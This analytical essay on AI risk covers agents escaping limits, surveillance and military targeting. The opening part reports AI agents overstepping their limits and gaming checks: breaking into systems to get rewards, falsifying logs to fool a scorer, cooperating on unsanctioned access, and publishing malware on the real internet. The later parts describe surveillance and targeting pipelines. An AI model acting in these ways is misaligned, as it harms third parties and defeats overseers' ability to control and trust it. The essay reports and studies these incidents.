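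Some agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks. They volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail so that others could learn from the result, and recruiters pressed reluctant agents to take part. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and, though nobody had given them this aim, went after passwords, access and information useful to the "swarm".

Hundreds of agents with different tasks sought the same means, but they were all trying to get past the same scorer, so their goals were less varied than Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence supposes. OpenAI thinks the cooperation spread from training in which models learn to share work through an approved channel. As with o3, training seems to have encouraged an aim that nobody intended.

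Imitation may explain some details, such as the talk of a swarm, but not why this behaviour became more common during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that had produced the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch, and had shared more data with one another without permission. Some had earned rewards this way. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score.

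Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of those METR examined succeeded on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This weakens the evidence for a plot against humans, although agents could use the same skill to fool people.

The behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the tendency to break into other systems fell by more than a factor of 100 in some experiments. A system with a fixed goal of gaining access to computers would presumably be harder to restrain this way, unless it was hiding the goal. Anyone who runs a similar model without those instructions and software would not get this reduction.

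The assigned task also matters in judging earlier escapes, two of which Fortune (2026) describes. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had got out of a closed test environment and emailed a researcher. Its testers had told it to try, so the case is evidence of ability. In May, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had been told to post test results on an internal channel but had bypassed its restrictions to publish them on a public site. This is small-scale evidence of a system disregarding its limits.

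### Claude and the real internet

The break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations, and the company later found a fourth case. Each time, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Its instructions set no limits on where to look and stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the machine online.

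In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. It needed an account to do this, and when one way of getting an account failed, it tried others until it succeeded. Fifteen real systems installed the software, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. This behavior was clearly goal-directed, like that of the chess program that finds another way to win when you block its attack, but the model's testers had set the goal.

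In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, as they often wrote in their reasoning. It called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In September, Anthropic revised part of that account and wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The revision came partly from an experiment broadly similar to the one on o3. Investigators restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and only unmistakable proof made it stop. Copies of the model that saw the evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model's belief that it was in a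 simulation looks more like an excuse for continuing than a reason. Anthropic now describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the re-runs.

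The faulty connection can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions even though the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose.

In the four cases, Anthropic still finds no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything. It is judging its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate independently. In a simulation of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the harmful action only after noting that the setting was simulated, so the lower figure may not carry over to the real world.

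### Machine goals and human decisions

None of these systems tried to take power over people for its own sake, and some of the most alarming behaviour came from attack tests with the safeguards off. This fits the view that people's choices matter most. OpenAI's staff also had warnings. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a later outage did not grasp how significant the messages were.

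Missing a warning is negligence at worst. It would be misuse only if the people in charge understood the likely harm and accepted it, and nothing in either company's account suggests that they did. The machine-goals view fits the break-in better, because an ordinary task led to an attack that no human wanted. But the break-in doesn't show that such systems would seek lasting control, which is the part of Carlsmith's argument that matters for existential catastrophe. Most of the systems' aims ended with the task, and the agents at OpenAI spent days trying to use deception to pass a check that didn't exist.

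The same abilities are useful to people with bad intentions. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents like these and use them against chosen targets. Those attackers might have trouble keeping their agents on target, as OpenAI did, and some of the damage would then fall on organisations nobody meant to attack.

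## Surveillance

A state that uses AI to find out who went to a protest march usually wants exactly what the software gives it. The worry here is human misuse, unlike with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which did something nobody had asked them to do. Much of the work of surveillance used to need people to watch, listen and compare records, and AI can now do most of it.

### From a crowd to a list of names

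Police who want to know who organised a march would start by collecting records. Phones, cars and household appliances all produce data about their owners, which companies gather and sell. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes this trade in its rules for buying such data. Collection took little labour even before recent AI, because a phone logs its own position and no detective has to follow its owner.

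Next, the police have to match the records to a person. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) points out that anyone who has used an X account even once to log in to a delivery service may have tied an anonymous account to a real name and address. Software can do this matching for a whole population, whereas clerks could do it only for a few suspects. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a city police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a face-recognition system to cover at least 30 million people.

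Searching speech and video used to take the most labour, because somebody had to listen or watch. London has cameras everywhere, but Ball writes that no one watches the footage. Software can now transcribe calls, and a language model can identify people in the transcripts who are arranging to meet, even if they never use the word "march". Other models can search a day of video for one face or one red rucksack.

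The police can then infer who knows whom and what they believe. A panel advising ODNI warned in 2022 that data on sale can identify people who attend protests or take part in certain religious activities, CBS News reported. It is much easier to establish that someone was at an event than what they believe. The phones of an organiser, a journalist and someone selling water would leave similar trails after an afternoon at the same march.

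Finally, software ranks people by how suspicious they look, and officers start with the highest-ranked. Officials choose the score at which someone becomes a suspect, but the suspect may never learn they were scored. Research described by Tech Policy Press lists "obscuring accountability" among the ways AI aids authoritarian practices, along with extending their reach and reducing their cost.

### What the labour used to cost

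Ball, who worked on *The Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks, recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent billions of dollars on mass data collection and struggled to show Congress any successes. Its best example was one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. In Ball's account, the agency collected far more than it could analyse.

A rough estimate shows how much AI could change this. The assumptions are:

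- A city has 1 million adults, and the state records half an hour of each person's speech every day.
- A human listener costs $10 an hour and works eight hours a day.
- Software transcribes and analyses an hour of speech for $0.10.
- The software flags 1% of people each day, and an officer, also at $10 an hour, spends 15 minutes on each.

| Method | Staff | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
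| People listen to everything | 62,500 | $5 million | $1.8 billion |
| Software listens and officers check the flags | about 310 | $75,000 | $27 million |

The second method costs about one sixty-seventh as much. If the software were ten times as expensive, the total would still be about a tenth of the cost of human listeners. The estimate leaves out the cost of making and storing the recordings, and of making arrests.

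The smaller staff may matter more than the lower cost. If people did the listening, the state would have to employ one adult in sixteen, and many of these listeners would know people on the recordings and might warn them. It is much easier to find 310 officers who will keep quiet.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

Cheap surveillance might still fail to keep order. The best measurement of whether it works comes from Beraja and colleagues, who compared Chinese police forces' purchases of face-recognition AI with later unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from face-recognition companies.

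Unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, led police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

This makes it hard to measure AI's effect on unrest. If police buy AI where there has been unrest, and unrest tends to recur, a simple comparison could make AI look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, for conditions in which unrest was more likely on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

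An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought 20 extra incidents to a prefecture would bring about 15. Where police had bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras together, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which fits the idea that the labour of watching limited surveillance.

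Unlike the weather, which is close to random, police purchases of AI may coincide with other efforts to prevent protests. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably isn't just a sign of richer or better-run local government. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion didn't explain it either. No such check can rule out methods that leave no public record, such as secret threats.

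The data are also compatible with an effect much smaller or larger than a quarter. Beraja and colleagues ran the main analysis with four sets of controls. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level with two of them, including the fullest, and only at the 10% level with the other two.

Police forces that bought more AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, an AI company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped fund better tools, some of which were exported.

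More recent evidence looks less favourable to the police. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests even as digital control has deepened. They accept that surveillance may still be preventing some dissent.

The two findings are compatible, because protests can increase even when surveillance prevents some of them. If unpaid wages and seized land would have raised the number of protests from 100 to 150, and surveillance prevented a quarter of those 150, there would still be about 113. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end before language models could cheaply read and summarise private conversations, so the effect may be different now.

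Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make more difference in countries that are only partly authoritarian. China added its software to a network of neighbourhood committees and local police built over decades. A government without such a network can now buy much of the technology as a ready-made package. Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested countries.

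### Buying data instead of asking a judge

In established democracies, the law is supposed to limit even cheap surveillance. US investigators often need a judge's permission to obtain private records, but they can buy similar records from a data broker without it.

On 18 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. FedScoop (2026) reported that Patel replied under oath that the bureau "uses all tools" and does buy commercially available information. The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that this reversed what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023. Patel described the purchases in general terms, but according to Biometric Update, Wyden took the answer as an admission about location data and called it "an outrageous end-run around the Fourth Amendment".

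Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases. FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* quotes the argument that the FBI should be free to buy what anyone else can buy if it helps to find a child molester or a cartel leader. The data may well help with such cases. But unlike advertisers, the police can use a person's location to arrest them, which is why the law usually sets stricter rules for police than for businesses. Wyden and others have introduced a bill that would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data without a warrant.

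The public knows more about intelligence agencies' data purchases than about those of the police. When ODNI published its advisers' 2022 report, the office of Senator Ron Wyden complained that ODNI didn't know which agencies were buying Americans' data. By September 2026, ODNI was publishing statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement. The change at ODNI is modest evidence that political pressure can make surveillance more visible, though publishing statistics doesn't reduce the amount of surveillance.

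Other agencies are also buying commercial data. The Department of the Air Force (2026) calls it "fundamentally essential" in guidance for the Space Force, and warns units that the data may expose information about Americans. The Intercept (2025) described plans for a shared platform where intelligence agencies could buy such data, and got no answer when it asked how the platform would use AI. European intelligence agencies buy data too. The technology policy think tank interface wants their overseers to inspect the logs and regularly assess what the data is for. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a budget of $28.7 billion for 2025, nearly triple that of 2024, according to Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026). That budget covers everything the agency does, so it is only an upper limit on surveillance spending.

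The newest worry is that agencies will use language models to search the data they have bought. Faiza Patel warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) that the Pentagon's access to commercial models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. At least one supplier, Anthropic, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance with its models.

Ball imagines how these tools might be used together. The government sends ICE agents into a city run by its opponents, and residents start to organise. Federal agencies use purchased data to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The FBI has spent months running hundreds of AI personas that pose as locals, and these get into the residents' private chat groups and collect names, times and meeting places. When the protest begins, face-recognition systems already hold the organisers' photographs, and the police are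 ready for mass arrests.

Ball presents this as a hypothetical, but says that all the technology already exists and is widely used. The FBI director confirmed in testimony that the bureau buys commercial data, and cameras that track number plates, such as Flock's, are common in the United States. The FBI personas are part of the hypothetical. Even if all the parts exist, a system that combines them may not work reliably. If four successive steps are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 66% of the time. A government that wanted to frighten people away from protests might still accept arresting the wrong person one time in three.

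### Why the software picks the wrong people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, think such errors are a serious weakness for rulers. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold. If officials set it low, they punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that more data and better engineering won't remove it.

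The problem is worst when real threats are rare. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government. With a low threshold, the software catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so the police get 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. With a high threshold, it catches only half the organisers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so the police get 500 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people.

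Cheap AI labour can improve this trade-off. The police could keep the low threshold and use a second system to check everyone on the list. If that system makes different mistakes from the first, clears 90% of the innocent people and keeps 90% of the organisers, the police are left with 810 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. The dilemma remains, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say it must, but the ruler catches many more opponents for the same number of innocent people caught.

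Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that people learn to evade the system. They cover their faces, write in code and stop posting in public, talking in private groups instead. Local officials have reason to manipulate the figures because their superiors judge them on keeping order. *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, the University of Georgia's summary of the research, adds that rulers benefit when citizens think the system sees everything, and lose some of that benefit when people discover how to evade it.

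Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero covid" policy, whose history they see as one of the cycles of tightening and sudden loosening that their theory predicts. Officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 people across the country protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules.

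The example shows that a heavily watched population can still force a government to change course. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because people were angry about the lockdowns themselves, and perfectly accurate enforcement might have made them just as angry. The government also stayed in power after dropping the policy.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related weakness more directly. The idea goes back to Ronald Wintrobe, who argued in 1998 that repression makes a dictator less secure by hiding discontent. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) explains that some authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls for this reason, to learn what people think without letting people find out what others think. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the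 problem is as real as it sounds.

Yang asked whether AI would help autocratic regimes when frightened people hide their views. In an experiment with data on censorship in China, the AI censored less accurately as existing censorship and repression increased, because frightened people had left less useful information in its training data. According to Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people showed what they really thought, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

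This is better evidence than the lockdowns, because it measures the failure directly. But the experiment concerned censorship, and newer language models are trained on text from all over the world, which includes plenty of dissent even if Chinese posts contain little. That should help them recognise coded complaints, but it won't reveal what people who never complain think.

A ruler may also tolerate the errors. The calibration dilemma depends on a backlash from innocent people, but the police platform in Xinjiang suggests that a government can accept many false alarms when they fall on a minority with little power to resist.

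### Could it make a regime permanent?

This kind of surveillance doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. Software that matches faces, transcribes calls or ranks suspects finishes each job and stops. The personas in Ball's scenario come closer to having goals, because an agent that has to win a group's trust over several months must change its approach as people react, but the police would still have chosen the goal. Surveillance therefore supports the view that people can do great harm with machines that have no goals of their own.

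The documented harm is oppression, some of it very severe, but nothing yet shows that it is permanent, so it falls short of an existential catastrophe. The Chinese data cover only a few years, and in them a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by only a quarter.

A ruler also needs people to stop the opponents that surveillance identifies. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that these people can shirk, disobey or change sides. In the city estimate, AI replaced more than 99% of the listeners but none of the officers who make arrests.

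Rulers can use the same tools on their own enforcers, though. At the prices assumed for the city, listening to 100,000 soldiers and police officers would cost about $2.7 million a year. A general planning to change sides would have to avoid discussing it near a microphone, which would make small conspiracies much harder. Surveillance would help the ruler less if most of the army refused an order on the same day, because the ruler would know who had disobeyed but have nobody to send after them.

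That last protection would weaken if AI also did the enforcing. *Law-Following AI* proposes to reduce this risk by designing AI agents to obey human laws. Without such a restraint, surveillance could help make a regime permanent, but AI enforcers that obeyed the regime would matter at least as much.

A surveillance system can outlast the regime that installed it. Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a government has connected face recognition to a national identity database, any government would find it politically and practically difficult to remove. Stopping a government from buying such a system is probably easier than persuading its successor to dismantle a working one.

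## Military targeting

Armies use AI to choose targets much as police use it to choose suspects. Software searches a mass of data and ranks what it finds, and people act on the ranking. But an army can't undo a strike the way police can release someone they arrested by mistake.

Most AI that armies use to find targets is decision support, meaning it ranks, flags or recommends targets while a person formally decides. When a strike kills the wrong people, the mistake could lie with the software or the person who approved the strike. The deaths might also not be a mistake, if a commander had decided in advance to accept them.

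### From data to a strike

The US military's main targeting system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, then helps officers identify and rank targets. When an officer selects a target, Maven proposes which unit should attack, from where and with what munitions, and the officer can set the attack in motion by clicking on a screen. Commanders used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

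Errors can enter at every step, and so can human policy.

| Step | How an error gets in | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A record is out of date, or a phone has changed hands | Which sources to use and how often to update them |
| Score or nomination | The software takes a civilian for a fighter | Who counts as a target and how high a score is enough |
| Human review | The reviewer misses the mistake | How long a review lasts and what it must check |
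| Strike | Civilians are nearby and nobody has seen them | Which weapon to use, when, and how many civilian deaths to accept |

A strike can be wrong even when the software works correctly. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that an early version of Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Three farm labourers were inside, on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it was no threat, and the published account doesn't explain why anyone thought it was. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

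### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed public account of AI targeting comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers involved in using AI in the Gaza war. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), his investigation for +972 Magazine, describes a system of the same name that marked people as suspected militants. According to The Conversation, Israel reportedly used two other systems alongside it. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picked out buildings to bomb. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families.

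Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 includes frequent changes of phone or address among the clues such a system could use, though many civilians also change address during a war. At its longest, Lavender's list of suspected militants had about 37,000 people on it.

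Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% correct. According to Abraham, the army then approved the use of the list without requiring officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer, a militant's cousin or a man who had bought a militant's old phone.

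One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. At half an hour a name, the same work would take more than nine years.

Much of the harm Abraham describes came from commanders' decisions. They set the score at which a person became a target, which changed the length of the target list. In the first weeks of the war, they allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and several times they accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior militant commander. The army also preferred to bomb suspects at home, because they were easier to find there. A source in +972's earlier investigation of Gospel, which Longreads (2023) excerpts, said of the civilian deaths that "nothing happens by accident", because the army knew how many civilians were in each home.

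The Israeli military denied much of this. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it called some of the claims baseless and said it does not use an AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives". It described its software as tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence from different sources. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since an army could describe a ranked list of suspects as a tool for analysts. But it is also about facts, because the officers say people barely checked the list.

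Fortune (2024) could not verify the claims. The officers are anonymous, though there are six of them and they describe their own work, some of it to their discredit. If they are right, the army knew roughly how often the list was wrong and had decided how many bystanders it was willing to kill. The people in charge would then have knowingly accepted that harm, which would make it misuse even if every strike hit the person on the list.

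### How a small error rate produces many wrong targets

If a list of 37,000 people is 90% correct, 3,700 of them are on it by mistake. Software doesn't have to be bad to make that many errors. If Lavender scored about 1.1 million adults, wrongly flagging just one innocent adult in 300 would be enough.

As with the police search for protest organisers, the list gets less reliable as real targets get rarer. Let p be the share of the population who are fighters, s the share of fighters the software flags, and f the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The share of the list that is correct is then

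ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose software scores 1 million adults. It flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| Fighters in the population | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |

The software is equally good in both rows. An army could easily move from the first row to the second during a long war, as fighters die or flee and civilians stay. To keep the list as reliable as before, the army would have to raise the threshold and accept fewer targets. But Abraham's sources describe superiors demanding more targets.

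Misidentification may still account for only a small share of the deaths. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes from a list that is 90% correct, and each strike kills five bystanders on average, well below the limit Abraham reports for junior militants.

| | Wrongly identified targets killed | Bystanders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Perfect software, so 100 fewer strikes | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
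| Same software, one bystander per strike | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

In this example, perfect software would save 600 lives and a stricter limit on bystanders would save 4,000. The numbers are invented, but the stricter limit would still save more lives under most assumptions in which each strike kills several bystanders.

Commanders chose to bomb junior militants at home, but AI let them apply that policy to thousands of people within weeks. Abraham reports that the army used to bomb people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Analysts working by hand would have taken years to supply the names and addresses that the new policy needed.

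### Maven and Claude in 2026

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Anthropic's Claude through the company's partnership with Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) adds, citing its own sources, that the military used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it.

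Nobody has publicly confirmed what Claude did. Axios could not establish its precise role, though the military had used it before to analyse satellite images and intelligence. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report. In the Journal's article, which To Vima republished, Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, and the Defense Department declined to comment. The reports are reasonable evidence that Claude played some part in the raid, but not that it chose any targets.

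The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February, involved AI on a much larger scale. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by the White House's count, US forces alone hit more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. According to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the US strikes.

Accounts differ on how much of this work language models did. Klare writes that Maven has included Claude since late 2024, and that the combined system can list targets by type, rank them by importance, review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that language models have a smaller role, scanning and summarising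 documents for Maven, and are far from being able to make targeting decisions. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others.

Even the smaller role could affect who dies. If a summary leaves out the only line mentioning a school, an officer may approve a strike they would have rejected after reading the full document.

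### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 to 182, and most of the dead were children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that US officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated data.

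The evidence so far suggests that the error was mainly human. Albergotti's sources think the base was probably on a list of targets that the US military had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread because the military's systems were not connected. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

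Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes notices in the targeting databases warning that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the notices for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

Other reports put some of the blame on AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) mentions accounts of over-reliance on it, and Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. These accounts may be compatible with Albergotti's. If an old record listed the school as a naval base, Maven could have passed the mistake on quickly to people who had little time to question it. But people under pressure to attack 1,000 targets in a day might have skipped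 the same checks with paper lists.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission thinks US forces aimed at the school building itself rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. This is consistent with the outdated coordinates, because someone can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school. The mission called the attack "indiscriminate", which is a different charge from intending to kill children.

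The unread note looks like negligence. The bypassed warnings come closer to misuse, because the commanders knew that some targets might have changed and went ahead, but nothing published shows that they knew about the school. The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing the findings of its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs the war, reportedly submitted a first version in April, but the Pentagon had not released any findings by late November.

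AI might even have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, though it isn't clear whether anyone asked for that. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

### Has AI made strikes safer?

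Supporters of Maven argue that it makes strikes more accurate. Shabibi used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to look for evidence of this in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the Airwars figures, which cover alleged US strikes.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
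|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 extra deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

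Neither increase can be confidently attributed to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules on when US forces could attack. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to isolate Maven's effect. The figures are still evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, since a large improvement in accuracy should have reduced deaths per strike.

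Maven also appears to have been worse than people at identifying objects, a basic part of the job, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Military Times. It was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has probably improved since then. Human analysts are not very safe either. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified.

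### Is the human in the loop a real check?

Armies usually answer worries about AI targeting by saying that a human in the loop must approve each strike. This safeguard works only if that person notices mistakes and can act on them.

One reason they might not notice is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that this could make approval "a mere formality". In the 2024 figures, analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and the software 60%, so an analyst who always deferred to the software would be right only 60% of the time.

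The Lavender officers describe something very similar. In testimony carried by Ednews, one said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a soldier grieving after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

This testimony is only weak evidence of automation bias as a psychological tendency, because the officers also had little time and orders that let them skip the checks. Even a suspicious person can't examine the intelligence on someone in 20 seconds. A better test would slip known errors into the list and measure how many the reviewers catch, first with 20 seconds for each name and then with half an hour. If they caught most of the errors with half an hour, the main problem would be the time limit, which a commander can change. If they still missed most of them, having a person review the list would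 offer little protection, even with more time.

In Minab, an analyst had noted the changes at the site, but the note didn't reach the people who needed it. The databases also carried warnings, which senior commanders overrode. A reviewer needs current information and the authority to stop a strike, as well as time. Institutions can also lose the people who do this work. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

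The officer who trusted the statistical mechanism also said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This bears on whether soldiers will refuse cruel orders. A soldier who has to study a family before bombing its house may object, but one who approves dozens of names a day may never learn enough about any of them to want to. In Abraham's account, the army still had a human in every loop but had lost much of what those humans could add.

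### Weapons that choose their own targets

Lavender and Maven do not attack anyone by themselves. An autonomous weapon does: once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without another human decision. There are several arrangements in between:

- With decision support, software recommends a target, and people choose it and carry out the attack.
- With human approval, the weapon finds a target but waits for a person to authorise the attack.
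- With a human veto, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time.
- With full autonomy, nobody reviews the target after activation.

These categories describe who has the formal power to decide, which can differ from who has real control. Someone with a veto, a live video feed and ten minutes to think may prevent more mistakes than someone who must approve every strike in 20 seconds. In September 2026, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

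For now, armies and arms makers mostly say they want to keep a person involved in targeting. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to a human operator. Albergotti found no sign that the US military or Palantir wants to remove people altogether, but people familiar with Palantir's ambitions expect language models to do more of the planning and possibly make targeting decisions autonomously.

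A weapon can operate autonomously without having a purpose of its own. A landmine kills without anyone approving the target, but it has no goal, and the person who laid it wanted it to explode when someone stepped on it. A drone sent to destroy every tank in a valley has to identify its targets, but its purpose is just as clearly human. If it hits a tractor, that is an error, and the commander is responsible because they accepted the risk.

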